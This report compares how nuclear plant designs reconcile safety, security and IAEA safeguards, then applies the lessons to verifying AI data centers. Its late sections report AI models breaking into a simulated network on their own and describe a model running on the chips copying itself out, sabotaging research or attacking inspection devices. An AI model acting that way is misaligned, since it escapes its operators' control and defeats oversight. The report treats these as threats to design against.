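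In August 2025, about 40 months into the assessment, the conflict over evacuation routes was still unresolved. The company had only initial concepts for its complete security system and planned to compare them with the fire safety design later. It plans two more versions of the case. Version 4 will be the last substantial revision for the GDA, and Version 5 will resolve any remaining questions from the regulators. The company concedes that it is hard to show in detail what early security work has changed, and suggests comparing the finished arrangements with those at older plants.

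The regulators originally expected to finish in August 2026, according to World Nuclear News' *UK assessment of Rolls-Royce SMR design progresses*. ONR later moved the date to December 2026, for a total assessment time of 57 months. It lists the design as in Step 3. Rolls-Royce SMR signed a contract in April 2026 to begin site-specific design for Wylfa, where a final investment decision is expected in 2029. Site-specific work can reveal practical problems that a generic review would miss, but it makes late changes to the standard layout more expensive.

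### Shorter reviews

Future assessments are meant to be much faster. Under an agreement of 15 September 2025, ONR and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) aim to review a reactor design within two years and license a site within one. If one has already assessed a design, the other will accept as much of that work as it can. A year later, ONR and the Environment Agency told ministers how they would speed up licensing, according to World Nuclear News' *UK nuclear regulators set out plans to implement reforms* (2026).

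Two years is less than half the time planned for the Rolls-Royce SMR review. A two-year review of that design would have ended in spring 2024, more than a year before the company could show even initial concepts for its security system. Vendors can avoid this problem by starting the review with a more finished design, but some of the walls that reviewers might want to move will then already be fixed.

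Regulators will also find it easier to accept each other's work on safety than on security, because a pipe breaks in much the same way in Britain as in the United States, but the two governments may expect different attackers.

The Xe-100, a pebble-bed reactor, may be an early test of joint review. World Nuclear News' *UK regulators to begin Xe-100 design assessment* (2026) reported in September that the British energy department had directed regulators to begin the reactor's Generic Design Assessment (GDA). The regulators will have to consider the burnup instruments and fuel canisters that safety, security and safeguards staff all depend on.

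### Duties on the operator

In the United States, 10 CFR 73.58, a rule the NRC adopted in 2009, governs the interface between safety and security at nuclear power plants. Before changing a plant's configuration, condition or security, the operator must assess and manage any harm the change could do to safety or security, including the emergency plan. The rule covers physical modifications, maintenance, new procedures, access restrictions and changes to guards' duties. If the operator finds a conflict, it must tell the appropriate staff and compensate for it.

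For example, if a maintenance crew wants to put up scaffolding beside a security fence for two weeks, the rule requires the operator to check beforehand whether an intruder could use it to get over the fence. If so, the operator might move the scaffolding or post a guard. Likewise, when security staff want a new vehicle barrier, the operator has to check whether a fire engine can still get through.

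The rule does not cover international safeguards, so the operator does not have to check whether the scaffolding blocks an inspector's camera. This gap matters little at most US plants, because the IAEA can inspect only facilities that the government has offered. It matters more for exported reactors, because a vendor used to the US rule may sell a design to a country where the IAEA inspects every plant.

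Belgian law requires operators to coordinate all three disciplines. An official can therefore ask an operator who consulted the safeguards staff and the guards about scaffolding. The duty falls on the operator even though the plant's layout may come from a foreign vendor.

| Review or rule | Applies to | Covers | Compulsory? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada's Vendor Design Review | Vendor | Safety, security, safeguards | No |
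| Britain's GDA | Vendor | Safety, security, safeguards, environment | No |
| US rule 10 CFR 73.58 | Operator of a power plant | Safety, security | Yes |
| Belgian law | Operator | Safety, security, safeguards | Yes |

In these four cases, the compulsory requirements apply to operators, and the reviews that could change a design are voluntary. Vendors have a commercial reason to request a review, since a favourable one reassures customers, but they also decide when it starts and how far it proceeds.

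Checks on operators will become more important in the United States if the NRC adopts the more flexible security rules it proposed in June 2026, because operators would have more opportunities to choose security measures that interfere with safety.

### Twenty-eight agreed positions

In its December 2023 report, the SMR Regulators' Forum tried to set out what regulators already agree on. The report contains 28 "common positions", which are agreements within a working group and do not bind any government.

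| Positions | Subject | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1–6 | Safety and security | Justify security claims for passive safety; coordinate emergency and security plans |
| 7–16 | Safety and safeguards | Approach the IAEA early; account for material from damaged fuel |
| 17–20 | Security and safeguards | Keep the two sets of cameras from interfering |
| 21–28 | All three | Put security and safeguards staff on the design team; protect digital controls |

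Ten of the positions concern safety and safeguards, the pair that specialists have studied least. Several are quite specific, such as how to verify fuel that has leaked from a damaged rod. The positions on all three disciplines are more general and mostly concern teamwork, training and data.

Under Position 6, developers should consider combined risks, especially where a reactor supplies heat to a neighbouring factory. A hydrogen plant next door could explode by accident and damage the reactor, or someone could blow it up to cause that damage. Safety and security reviewers would both need to know how much hydrogen is stored there and how far it is from the reactor.

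The Forum's position on changes to a running plant goes no further than the US rule. Position 4 says that the process for evaluating changes should consider safety and security, but it omits safeguards. Under Position 3, developers should identify conflicts between safety and security and minimize them during design, but the position does not specify which should take priority. Regulators from several countries probably could not have agreed on a ranking, and a fixed ranking would give bad results in some cases.

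The Forum admits that full integration will be "both complex and challenging", and considers replacing the separate principles by which regulators assess safety, security and safeguards neither realistic nor necessary. In position 27, it instead asks each regulator to review its higher-level guidance so that specialists can work together. This aim is modest, but it lets specialists keep their own standards and start working together without waiting for new ones.

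### Reviewing a design when the threat is secret

If a workshop uses a generic threat instead of the secret one, as the Forum suggests, safety engineers can help work out which equipment an attacker might disable and what the consequences would be.

A smaller group with security clearance still has to check the workshop's results against the real threat. Suppose the workshop settles on a wall 40 centimetres thick and the cleared group asks for 60. The safety engineers can then check whether the thicker wall narrows an escape route, but they can also guess that the real threat involves more explosives than the generic one. Using a generic threat somewhat stronger than the real one would avoid most such corrections, but it would require some unnecessary concrete.

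In its 2026 report, ONR describes plans to help an international group develop a "representative" design basis threat that countries can share, as part of an IAEA initiative to harmonize regulation. A vendor could design against this threat once, and each country would then check whether its own threat is worse in any respect. Sharing the threat would also make it easier for one regulator to use another's security review.

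*Proceedings of the Workshop on the Integration of Safety, Security, and Safeguards* (Miller, Matrachisia and colleagues, 2024) summarizes a December 2023 NRC meeting for which more than 340 people registered. Participants wanted a standard way to balance secrecy against the benefits of sharing information, possibly by widening the definition of who needs to know.

Rolls-Royce SMR's published security chapter, for example, lists the security benefits of four features of the plant's compact design, including a smaller area to defend and the screening effect of the berm. The matching column of security hazards is redacted. There are good reasons not to publish a list of weaknesses, but readers without clearance see only the benefits and have to rely on ONR to examine the hazards.

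### Separate mandates and unaware vendors

A national regulator cannot decide for the IAEA whether its inspectors will be able to do their work, so even a successful GDA leaves that question partly open. Early contact with the IAEA is voluntary, but a regulator could encourage it by asking the vendor, at the first meeting, for a record of its discussions with the agency.

The US use of the word "safeguards" can hide a gap between the NRC's mandate and the IAEA's. In the proceedings of the NRC workshop, the word refers to material control and accounting. A US vendor could therefore truthfully report that it had integrated safety, security and safeguards without having considered where an IAEA inspector would attach a seal. An IAEA speaker at the workshop did explain international safeguards to companies hoping to export.

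Vendors differ in how much they know about safeguards. The Forum finds some developers of small reactors unfamiliar with detailed safeguards requirements, while industry speakers at the NRC workshop said that US vendors had invested heavily in all three disciplines from the start. Companies that send speakers to such a workshop are probably among the better informed. Focus Area 15 in Canada and the separate safeguards chapter in Britain help less informed vendors most, because a vendor has to demonstrate some knowledge of safeguards to get through the review.

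### Too little regulation?

Specialists at the February 2024 workshop of the Institute of Nuclear Materials Management (INMM) most often named a lack of regulations as an obstacle. Williams and colleagues collected written feedback after each session. A lack of regulations came up in 8 of 22 responses after the session on safety and security, and in 4 of 11 after the session on all three disciplines. After the session on security and safeguards, the most common answer was a lack of experience, which came up in 3 of 13 responses.

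Both of the larger results are 36 percent, but they are weak evidence. Even if the 11 responses were a random sample, the true share could be anywhere from about 15 to 65 percent. The responses were in fact voluntary, from an audience of about 75. Some people may also have given the same answer after both sessions, so the two counts can't simply be added. Williams and colleagues acknowledge the small sample but consider the findings likely to apply more widely, because participants came from research, government, regulation and industry. That variety helps but doesn't make up for the small number of responses.

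The counts also do not show what kind of rule the respondents wanted. A detailed rule might specify the distance between a security barrier and an inspector's cabinet, but it would soon be wrong for some new reactor. The Forum describes a shift towards regulation that sets goals and lets the vendor choose how to meet them. A vendor can then use one thick wall for several purposes without asking for an exemption, if it can justify the choice.

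A short procedural rule would fit this approach better than detailed requirements. The NRC could add safeguards to the checks that operators already make under 10 CFR 73.58, at least for plants open to IAEA inspection. Regulators could also require vendors to submit a list of the conflicts they found and how they resolved them. Neither measure would dictate a design. However, vendors could treat the list as a formality unless reviewers compared it with the drawings.

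### One regulator or several

ONR and the CNSC each regulate safety, security and safeguards. In France, a government department handles nuclear security and a separate authority handles safety. The main practical advantages of a single regulator are that specialists can meet without an agreement between agencies and that a vendor is less likely to receive contradictory instructions.

ONR's experience gives some support to this. Barley and Halhead, whom the Forum quotes, report that recent assessments brought cyber security experts together with the engineers who review safety-related control systems. The two groups held joint meetings, assessed risks more broadly, and accepted that each would keep its own vocabulary, since their methods were often similar. Barley and Halhead are less enthusiastic about the study of vital areas, which used the safety case but may not have been a full joint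 assessment of risk.

Combining the disciplines in one regulator can also make disagreements harder to see. If separate safety and security agencies disagree about a door, each has to state its position to the other, often in writing. Within a single agency, a manager may settle the matter quickly without the vendor learning of the objection. The larger group of specialists, which at a nuclear regulator is usually safety, may also prevail out of habit.

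Rolls-Royce SMR gives a mild example of this way of thinking in its security chapter, where it reasons from ONR's purpose that security measures exist to enhance safety and ensure that safety functions work. That is a fair description of protection against sabotage, but a thief or a state can take nuclear material without disturbing any safety function. Theft and diversion therefore need reviewers who do not regard security as a branch of safety.

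A single regulator can review safety, security and safeguards while keeping its specialists' judgements separate. ONR (2024) published its Step 2 safeguards assessment of the Rolls-Royce SMR as a separate specialist report, so the safeguards assessor's conclusions can be read apart from the overall verdict. The NRC lets its staff object formally, as its security specialist did over the draft rule for advanced reactors. Specialists could meet early to look for conflicts, write their assessments separately, and then record any disagreement and who settled it.

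National agencies, however they are organised, cannot provide a fully independent check on safeguards, because they belong to the state being inspected. The IAEA provides that check from outside, but it does not license plants. If a safety regulator and a vendor agree on a layout that hides the fuel, the IAEA can object but can't withhold the construction licence.

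## The same conflicts in AI data centers

No international agency has the right to inspect AI data centers the way the IAEA inspects nuclear plants. Researchers have proposed ways to check what the chips in a data center are doing, in case governments agree to limit advanced AI. Under such an agreement, data centers would have to be safe, secure and open to verification at once, and their designers would face conflicts over doors, seals and data much like those at nuclear plants.

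### What each demand means in a data center

Safety here means protecting people, equipment and service. In a fire, for example, workers must be able to escape, the servers should survive, and the banks or hospitals that rely on them should not lose service for long. The behaviour of the AI models is a separate matter, because a data center with good fire protection can still run a model that gives dangerous advice. This section discusses model behaviour only as something that outsiders may want to test.

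Security means protecting the chips and, above all, the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) mentions a model at Meta with 2 trillion weights. At one byte each, they take up 2 terabytes, which fits on a pocket-sized drive.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is the strictest published plan for preventing such a theft. "Security Level 5", a term from a 2024 RAND report on protecting weights, refers to defense against the most capable state agencies, with the equivalent of 1,000 experts working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion. The standard places sensitive machines in hardened "Red Zones" with no connection to outside networks, and keeps the weights in even more isolated "Weight Enclaves"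 inside them. It is a first draft that AI companies could meet by 2028 or 2029, so there is still time to change it to suit firefighters and inspectors.

Verification means that an outside party checks whether an operator uses its chips as declared. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, break this down into four questions:

1. Did the operator really train or run its models in the way it declared?
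2. Do those models, and the data and code behind them, comply with the rules?
3. Are the chips in known data centers also doing undeclared work?
4. Are there hidden data centers?

Answering the first three questions requires evidence from inside the building. Baker and colleagues consider only uses of thousands of chips over several months, and they warn that nobody has yet built or stress-tested many of the technologies. They report one trial, in which the UK AI Security Institute used chips' security features to run confidential safety evaluations with the AI company Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined. That trial addressed part of the second question with a willing company, and did not test whether an operator could hide work from an inspector.

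### Getting out of a locked hall

Thiergart and colleagues want a mantrap at every entry to and exit from a Red Zone. They also require two authorized people to be present at all times, and a constant escort for anyone without the highest clearance, including a vendor's technician. They prohibit windows except where a safety code requires one, and that window must be shielded and must not open. Because people cannot escape through it, the designer may have to add a second door.

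Many data centers fight fires with gas because water ruins electronics. A typical system gives perhaps 30 seconds' warning before the gas fills the hall, and some of these gases work by lowering the oxygen level. If 20 people are in the hall and the mantrap lets two through every 15 seconds, the last pair gets out after two and a half minutes. The fire alarm therefore has to release both mantrap doors for people leaving, as at a nuclear plant. The doors also have to close again behind them, because the gas puts out the fire only if it stays in the hall.

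A thief could use those open doors to walk out with a drive. Searching people at the assembly point would help, but encryption is a better protection. Under the draft standard, the weights exist in readable form only inside the chips while they are computing, so a stolen drive would be useless without the keys. Security planners would then have much less reason to object to a free exit. Encryption does not stop people from carrying out chips, but a server with eight of them is too heavy to remove unnoticed in an evacuation.

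Firefighters have more trouble getting in, because they have no clearance and an office worker cannot escort them through smoke. Thiergart and colleagues reproduce a caution from the US standards institute NIST about requiring two people to approve an action when public safety depends on an immediate response. The practical answer is probably to let the crew in without an escort and inspect the hall for planted devices afterwards.

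Once inside, the crew may lose contact with the officer outside. Red Zones have shielding because escaping radio signals can reveal what the equipment is doing, but it also blocks firefighters' radios. A designer could install an antenna inside the hall, with a cable through the wall that stays disconnected until a fire alarm sounds. Planning a filtered opening for that cable before construction is much easier than cutting one through finished shielding.

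### The Daejeon fire

The fire at South Korea's National Information Resources Service in Daejeon shows how secrecy can interfere with fire prevention. The building held ordinary government servers, not AI chips, but it had the same backup batteries and restricted halls as AI data centers. The Korea Times' *Subcontracting to unlicensed firms blamed for last year's data center fire* (2026) covers the state auditors' findings, published that September. Five months before the fire, the National Fire Agency had decided to inspect the data center, but an official there refused, saying the server rooms were a security zone.

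An official at the same data center had turned away fire inspectors for security reasons, yet unvetted workers were able to get in to replace its batteries. The data center's contractor passed the job to another company, which passed it to two unlicensed firms. The data center knew that outsiders would be coming but did not check their licences. The workers left the power to the battery rack on, and the fire broke out on 26 September 2025.

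According to Asia Business Daily's *Occurred While Power Was Being Cut Off for Battery Replacement*, the fire began at about 8:20 p.m. when a lithium-ion battery exploded on the fifth floor, and firefighters took about ten hours to bring it under control. Asia Business Daily's *Financial Services Restored* explains that the gas system went off but did not put out the fire because burning lithium batteries produce their own oxygen. Water would have cooled them, but the data center asked firefighters not to spray it on the equipment.

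That request put two safety goals in conflict, because it protected the equipment in the short term but let the fire spread. It turned out to be a poor tradeoff, and services took 95 days to return to normal. The data center had estimated the damage at 59.7 billion won. The auditors included the costs to society and estimated 351.1 billion, almost six times as much. An operator that counts only its own losses will be too reluctant to use water.

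Firefighters may not know where the batteries are. According to Asia Business Daily, Kim Seonghoe, a member of parliament, pointed out after the fire that official fire survey reports must show where hazardous materials are but leave out lithium batteries. Putting the batteries in a separate room outside the secure zone would help both safety and security. Fire inspectors and battery technicians could visit without going near the servers, and firefighters could flood the room with water.

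### A switch that cuts everything

Firefighters want to know that the power is off before they use water. At the French company OVHcloud's site in Strasbourg, that took almost three hours. The timeline below combines the French industrial accident investigators' findings, as reported in DatacenterDynamics' *OVHcloud SBG2 fire report reveals water was detected near power inverters*, with the local fire service's findings, which a reader copied to NANOG, a mailing list for network engineers.

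| Time on 10 March 2021 | Event |
|---|---|
| 00:35 | Alarm sounds; fire starts in two power rooms of one building |
| 00:42 | A guard has evacuated the building |
| 00:59 | Firefighters arrive |
| 01:13 | Staff cut the building's emergency power |
| 01:20 | The electricity company's team arrives |
| 01:28 | Staff cut emergency power to the other three buildings |
| 01:30 | Fire has spread through the first building |
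| 03:28 | The site's power supply is off, but the inverters are still live |

The evacuation took seven minutes, and nobody died. Cutting the power was harder, because the site had no general cut-off and the electricity company's technicians struggled to disconnect it. TechRadar's *Remember the OVHcloud data center fire?* reports that firefighters met electric arcs more than a metre long around the door of the power room. Cutting the power earlier would have made their work much less dangerous, though it might not have saved the building, which also had no automatic extinguishers and had wooden ceilings rated to resist fire for an hour.

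A single switch for the whole site also makes sabotage easier. Hiding it in a locked room protects the service but brings back the firefighters' problem. If it is on the building's network, a hacker may be able to operate it from another country. Engineers could wire it so that the power goes off whenever the cable breaks, which is safest for the crew, but then a saboteur could shut off the site's power by cutting the cable.

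A better arrangement would let one person cut the power and require two to restore it. The switch could stand near the fire crew's entrance, within sight of the guards, with its own wiring and no network connection. It has to disconnect the batteries and inverters as well as the grid. Each building should have its own switch, so that a fire or a saboteur doesn't stop the entire site. BTW Media's *The OVHcloud fire showed that data locality is not disaster separation* describes how two buildings at Strasbourg also went offline, though the initial fire did not consume them. Separate switches would not have kept those buildings running throughout, because they also needed inspection and cleaning.

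How closely to guard the switch depends on what the hall does. A failed training run restarts from its last saved state. Salpekar and colleagues report that this takes up to ten minutes with about 100,000 chips, though recovering from a power cut would take longer. A training hall would therefore lose hours of work in an unnecessary cut, which is acceptable in exchange for a switch that firefighters can reach. A hall that runs services for hospitals needs a backup site before it can accept the same risk.

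Security equipment can interrupt service even when there is no fire. Thiergart and colleagues require two encryption devices from different suppliers, in series, on every link between sites. If either device fails, it blocks all traffic on the link. If each is out of action 0.1 percent of the time, a link with one device is down for about 9 hours a year and a link with two for about 17.5. Adding a second pair in parallel would reduce this to about two minutes a year if failures were independent, but the operator would need four devices for each link. Thiergart and colleagues list this kind of redundancy among their open questions.

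### Sixteen broken seals a week

An inspector could put a seal on a server to show whether anyone has opened it to add, remove or alter a chip. A cask of spent fuel can stay shut for decades, but servers break down all the time. During training on about 32,000 chips at Meta, Salpekar and colleagues recorded 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day, 78 percent of them due to hardware. If a server holds eight chips, a hall of 10,000 chips has 1,250 servers:

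1,250 × (2.3 ÷ 1,000) × 7 ≈ 20 interruptions a week

20 × 0.78 ≈ 16 hardware failures a week

If technicians opened a server after every hardware failure, they would break about 16 seals a week, or 800 a year. Other published failure rates would give different totals for the same hall. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites IBM's hardware failure rate of 2 to 5 percent a month, which this report treats as a share of servers.

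| Published rate | Failures a week with 10,000 chips |
|---|---|
| Meta, 32,000 chips, hardware only | 16 |
| Meta, 100,000 chips: one failure every 18 minutes | 56 |
| Lablup, 504 chips: 17 failures in 55 days | 43 |
| IBM: 2 to 5 percent a month | 6 to 14 |

The two highest figures include failures that don't need hands-on repair. In Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a report on a South Korean cluster of newer chips, the recommended response to ten of the 17 failures was a restart or a reset. Because 17 is a small sample, chance alone could put the true weekly figure anywhere from about 25 to 70.

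*Leto* (2026) gives a way to exclude failures that a restart fixes. In 19 large training jobs at the Chinese company ByteDance, restarting on the same hardware resolved 22.7 percent of failures, while the share was 73 percent in a study of 256 chips. If these shares apply to Meta's 20 interruptions a week, between 5 and 16 need a reset, repair or replacement. Sixteen broken seals a week is therefore a cautious planning figure, since the real number could be as low as 5.

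How much a broken seal matters depends on what is behind it. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers sealing a single chip, a tray of chips, a rack or something larger, and notes that the choice affects maintenance as well as security. If one seal covers a rack of 72 chips, sixteen openings a week put up to 1,152 chips in doubt, compared with 128 if each server has its own seal. Sealing each chip separately would reduce the number further. Only about 32 percent of Meta's interruptions, or roughly six a week, came from the chips' own memory and circuits, and a technician could replace those chips without opening their enclosures. However, network cards and wiring would then be outside the seal, where an operator could tamper with them.

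Some proposed enclosures do more than show that someone has opened them. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes an enclosure that holds the chip and a second processor that monitors it. Opening the enclosure wipes the secret keys of both and can optionally destroy the chip. If such enclosures surrounded whole servers and used that option, sixteen repairs a week would destroy 128 chips a week, or about two thirds of the hall's chips in a year. Even with enclosures around single chips, six failures a week at $30,000 per chip would cost more than $9 million a year if nobody could repair them. An enclosure that can destroy its contents therefore needs a way for the operator and the inspector to open it together without doing so.

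Inspectors can watch repairs in batches instead of attending each one as it happens. Lablup's cluster had three spare servers for 60 in use, and the same ratio would give the larger hall about 60 spares, enough to last nearly four weeks at 16 failures a week. Staff could switch failed servers off and leave them sealed until an inspector came, once a fortnight, to watch technicians repair about 32 of them.

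The technicians are often outsiders too. *SIGMA* (2025), an account of a training platform with up to 2,144 chips, identifies the schedules of outside repair services as the main limit on how fast servers return to service. Under the draft security standard, a repair might involve a vendor's technician, two cleared employees and, if verification is required, an inspector. If each repair takes these four people two hours, 16 repairs a week take 128 working hours, more than three full-time jobs.

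The parties may also disagree about what to do with a broken part. The vendor may want it back to find out what went wrong. Security staff would rather destroy it, because a failed drive may hold data and a chip may hold secret keys. An inspector wants to record its serial number and see where it goes, since a chip reported as broken could end up in a hidden data center. One solution is to wipe or remove any storage, record the chip in front of the inspector and destroy it on site, but the vendor then learns nothing about the fault. A small workshop inside the secure zone would let the vendor examine the chip before it is destroyed.

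Large-scale cheating through false repairs would be slow. To divert 1,000 chips this way, an operator would have to falsify about 125 server repairs, which is every repair in the hall for eight weeks. Inspectors should still look for servers that staff open repeatedly, because a few troublesome machines are normal and could provide cover for tampering. In Lablup's cluster, three of the 63 servers accounted for more than half of the times staff took a machine out of use.

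Cameras could show what happened while a seal was broken. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), data centers already have cameras, but inspectors would more likely install their own and point them at the chips. Thiergart and colleagues allow no cameras or microphones in Red Zones. Their rule appears under conferencing equipment, so they may not have had inspectors in mind, but as written it would keep out an inspector's camera. A wired camera might satisfy the purpose of the rule if it stored its pictures in a locked box in the hall and both sides viewed them there.

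### Telemetry, taps and meters

Operators already collect most of the data an inspector would want. At Meta, a monitoring tool gathers records from every chip in a training job every 5 to 20 seconds to find the cause of failures. Five organisations shared a monitoring system on Lablup's cluster, which helped them find a storage problem that none could have isolated alone. Sharing this data with an inspector would take little extra work. But those five organisations all wanted the training to succeed, whereas a dishonest operator could run a secret job on 1,000 chips and report them as idle or under repair.

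Baker and colleagues describe three technical sources of evidence that would depend less on the operator's honesty. Chips could keep their own records, devices on the network could record the data passing between chips, and meters could measure physical quantities such as power.

| Evidence | What it can show | How an operator might defeat it | What it might leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator's telemetry | Whatever the operator reports | Change the reporting software | Little that the operator has not chosen to share |
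| On-chip records | Code, data and models used | Break the chip's security features | Anything that a flaw in those features exposes |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips | Send traffic around the tap | Weights and training data |
| Power meters | Roughly how much work the chips do | Pass off hidden work as inefficiency | Details of the computation, if readings are very frequent |

On-chip records start with secure boot, which lets a chip run only approved system software. That software logs the code and data the chip used and signs the record with a key that the operator cannot read. The draft security standard calls for many of the same features, so chips that protect weights well would also be easier to verify. Current chips are not secure enough for either purpose. Thiergart and colleagues note that commercial designs are not meant to resist physical attacks, and an operator who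 wants to cheat has the chips in its own building. Baker and colleagues write that researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in related Intel and AMD technologies in 2024. Designers cannot repair flaws in finished hardware, and replacing 4 million chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

A tap avoids this by using a separate device, which inspectors could add to existing chips. It conflicts with the draft standard, which requires chips to encrypt everything they send each other, so a tap on the cable would record only scrambled data. A fingerprint, a short number computed from the data that changes if anyone alters them, would still be useful. The operator could keep the scrambled traffic and later hand over a few pieces chosen by the inspector, with their keys, in a protected room. The inspector would check that the pieces match the fingerprints. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without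 Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway device with taps that capture and process a cluster's traffic for later checks. The design is schematic, and inspectors would also have to check that no cable bypasses the device.

The conflict between power meters and security is easier to settle. Thiergart and colleagues want filters on the power supply, because rapid changes in a chip's consumption can reveal what it is computing. An inspector who only wants to know how much work the hall is doing can put a meter on the grid side of the filter and read it once an hour. Suppose each of the 10,000 chips uses a kilowatt at full power. A secret job on 1,000 otherwise idle chips would add about 1 megawatt, which any commercial meter would register. But the inspector also has to estimate how much power the declared work should need, and if that estimate could be off by 1.5 megawatts, the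 inspector could not detect the secret job. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* adds that a mixture of old and new chips makes this kind of accounting difficult.

Baker and colleagues also suggest gathering evidence from people through interviews, whistleblower programmes and intelligence work. These methods require no new equipment, though it is unclear how well they would work against loyal staff. They also conflict with security rules, because an operator's insider threat programme looks for employees who pass information to outsiders, which is what whistleblowers do. A narrow, confidential channel to the inspectorate could let staff report a violation without revealing weights or code, provided the operator's monitoring does not identify who used it.

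*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates ordinary inspections as deployable now, but they take a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring. The most demanding level of audit it discusses, which combines short-notice visits with continuous monitoring to detect active deception, is "not yet technically and organizationally feasible".

### Keeping the weights in during an inspection

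The draft standard protects weights from theft with a physical limit on how fast data can leave the enclave. At 1 megabit per second, copying out a 2-terabyte model would take about 185 days, even if an attacker controlled every computer inside.

Raw data from network taps would not fit through such a narrow opening. Each of Lablup's servers can exchange 3.2 terabits per second with the others, so a hall with 1,250 of them can carry 500 terabytes per second at full capacity. To take out one millionth of that, inspectors would need a link of 500 megabytes per second, and a thief could use the same link to remove the whole model in 67 minutes.

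The analysis therefore has to happen inside, and only the result can leave. Baker and colleagues propose "trusted clusters", small groups of computers that the two sides secure together. The inspectorate supplies the chips and guards them against tampering. The operator controls the surrounding room, blocks radio signals and limits what leaves. The cluster could repeat randomly chosen segments of a training run and check whether the results approximately match the operator's. If the only output is "pass" or "fail", an inspector cannot use it to steal a model. However, an operator can sometimes construct false records that pass, and researchers are still working on tests to expose them.

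The operator also worries that the inspectorate's equipment, such as a tap or a meter, could contain a hidden transmitter or a way to shut the chips down. Baker and colleagues suggest that all parties use the same simple, openly published designs. The operator could scan each device and take a random sample apart. If inspectors supply 200 devices and 10 contain a transmitter, taking 20 apart gives the operator a 66 percent chance of finding at least one transmitter, and taking 50 apart raises it to about 95 percent. Inspectors have to check that the operator returned the same devices it scanned, unmodified. Operators would have staff accompany inspectors at all times.

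Secret tests are harder to fit into a secure enclave. An inspector testing whether a model can help someone make a weapon would prefer to keep the questions secret, because the operator could otherwise train the model to fail them. But the draft standard allows only tested and signed code to run next to the weights, and it requires all outside data to be screened for hidden attacks on the model. The operator therefore has to read both the test code and the questions before the test can run.

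The two sides could handle the test code and the questions separately. The operator would examine and sign a fixed test program that can put questions to the model but cannot read its weights, and that reports only a score. The inspector would supply encrypted questions, and a screening program that both sides trust would check them inside the trusted cluster. However, Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that no existing screening method stops a sophisticated attacker, so an operator that accepts questions it has not read would be relying mainly on the limit on what information can leave the cluster.

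### Attackers that never get tired

Verification devices would have to withstand AI models that can break into well-defended networks without help. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) describes how, in every completed run, two OpenAI models compromised the hardest simulated company network the institute had built. The institute had not planted a route into the network, so the models had to find their own. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every attempt.

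According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra broke in 12 times out of 12, and its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50. If its true success rate were below 78 percent, it would have less than a 5 percent chance of succeeding in all 12 runs. The conditions favoured the models because the institute had switched off their safeguards, no defenders were watching, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre nevertheless responded that organisations must reassess their resilience now.

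The test makes it look reckless to connect verification devices to an ordinary office network. It also weakens any plan that relies on attackers being few or expensive, since an operator could run such a model against an inspector's device for weeks and let it test attacks on a copy. The test does not show that these models could defeat a well-designed tap or meter, which would have far fewer programs and users than a company network.

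The attacker might also be the model running on the chips. Thiergart and colleagues treat a model that tries to copy itself out, or to sabotage research, as a kind of insider, though their first draft has no measures specific to this threat. Such a model could attack a network tap through the data it produces, because the tap has to process that data. A tap that only computes fingerprints would be much safer than one that interprets what passes through it, since complicated software has more mistakes for an attacker to exploit.

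Every device will still have flaws. If the operator and the inspectorate must both approve each update, a known flaw could go unfixed for weeks while they review the fix. If either can install updates alone, it can also install a back door. The two sides could agree in advance to take a device offline as soon as either reports a serious flaw, and to rely on seals and power meters until both have approved the repair.

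## How far nuclear design practice carries over to AI data centers

The way nuclear designers organize their work carries over well to data centers, but their measuring methods do so less well, because plutonium stays where it is until someone moves it, while a computation leaves little behind once it ends.

### Working habits that transfer

Data center designers can follow nuclear designers in identifying who or what each requirement guards against. Fire engineers plan for faulty batteries, security planners for thieves and disloyal staff, and inspectors for cheating by the operator or its government. The operator also has to treat the inspectors as possible thieves. This precaution matters more than at a nuclear plant because inspectors could copy data such as model weights, which they can't do with fuel assemblies.

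*There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a working draft posted on the forum LessWrong, points out that a government that has signed an agreement and wants to look compliant has to stay hidden every time it cheats, whereas an ordinary attacker may need to succeed only once and may not mind being noticed. Random checks therefore work well against such a government. If operators misdeclared 1 percent of their jobs, 300 random checks would have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one false declaration (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰), however large the data center.

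The nuclear practice of reserving space and cable routes carries over to AI data centers almost unchanged. According to *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* (nacicankaya, research note, last updated April 2026), optical taps, which divert a little of the light in a fiber, are practical on single-mode fiber, but the multimode fiber common on short links would probably need new transceivers first. It also helps to run outside connections, storage traffic and chip-to-chip traffic on separate cables. A designer can specify single-mode fiber and separate cables at little cost before anyone orders the cable.

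Baker and colleagues suggest borrowing another IAEA practice, which is to visit a building during construction to check that it has no hidden rooms or piping. A secret room full of chips would need power and cooling, so inspectors could also compare the size of the cables and pipes with the declared number of racks.

Bringing in the specialists before the layout is fixed makes as much sense for data centers as for reactors, but they would have to work faster. Britain's assessment of the Rolls-Royce reactor is due to take 57 months, and a data center's first chips would be well out of date by then. Giving the specialists a few weeks with the drawings and the authority to change the layout would be more useful. Companies that repeat a standard hall could have its design reviewed once, as reactor vendors do.

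Keeping verification data out of the operator's sole control also carries over, with one change. Inspectors at a nuclear plant sometimes hide their readings from the operator, but a data center's operator has to see everything that leaves, because it might contain secrets. An optical splitter can give the operator a copy of every message a tap sends to the inspectors without letting the operator alter the original.

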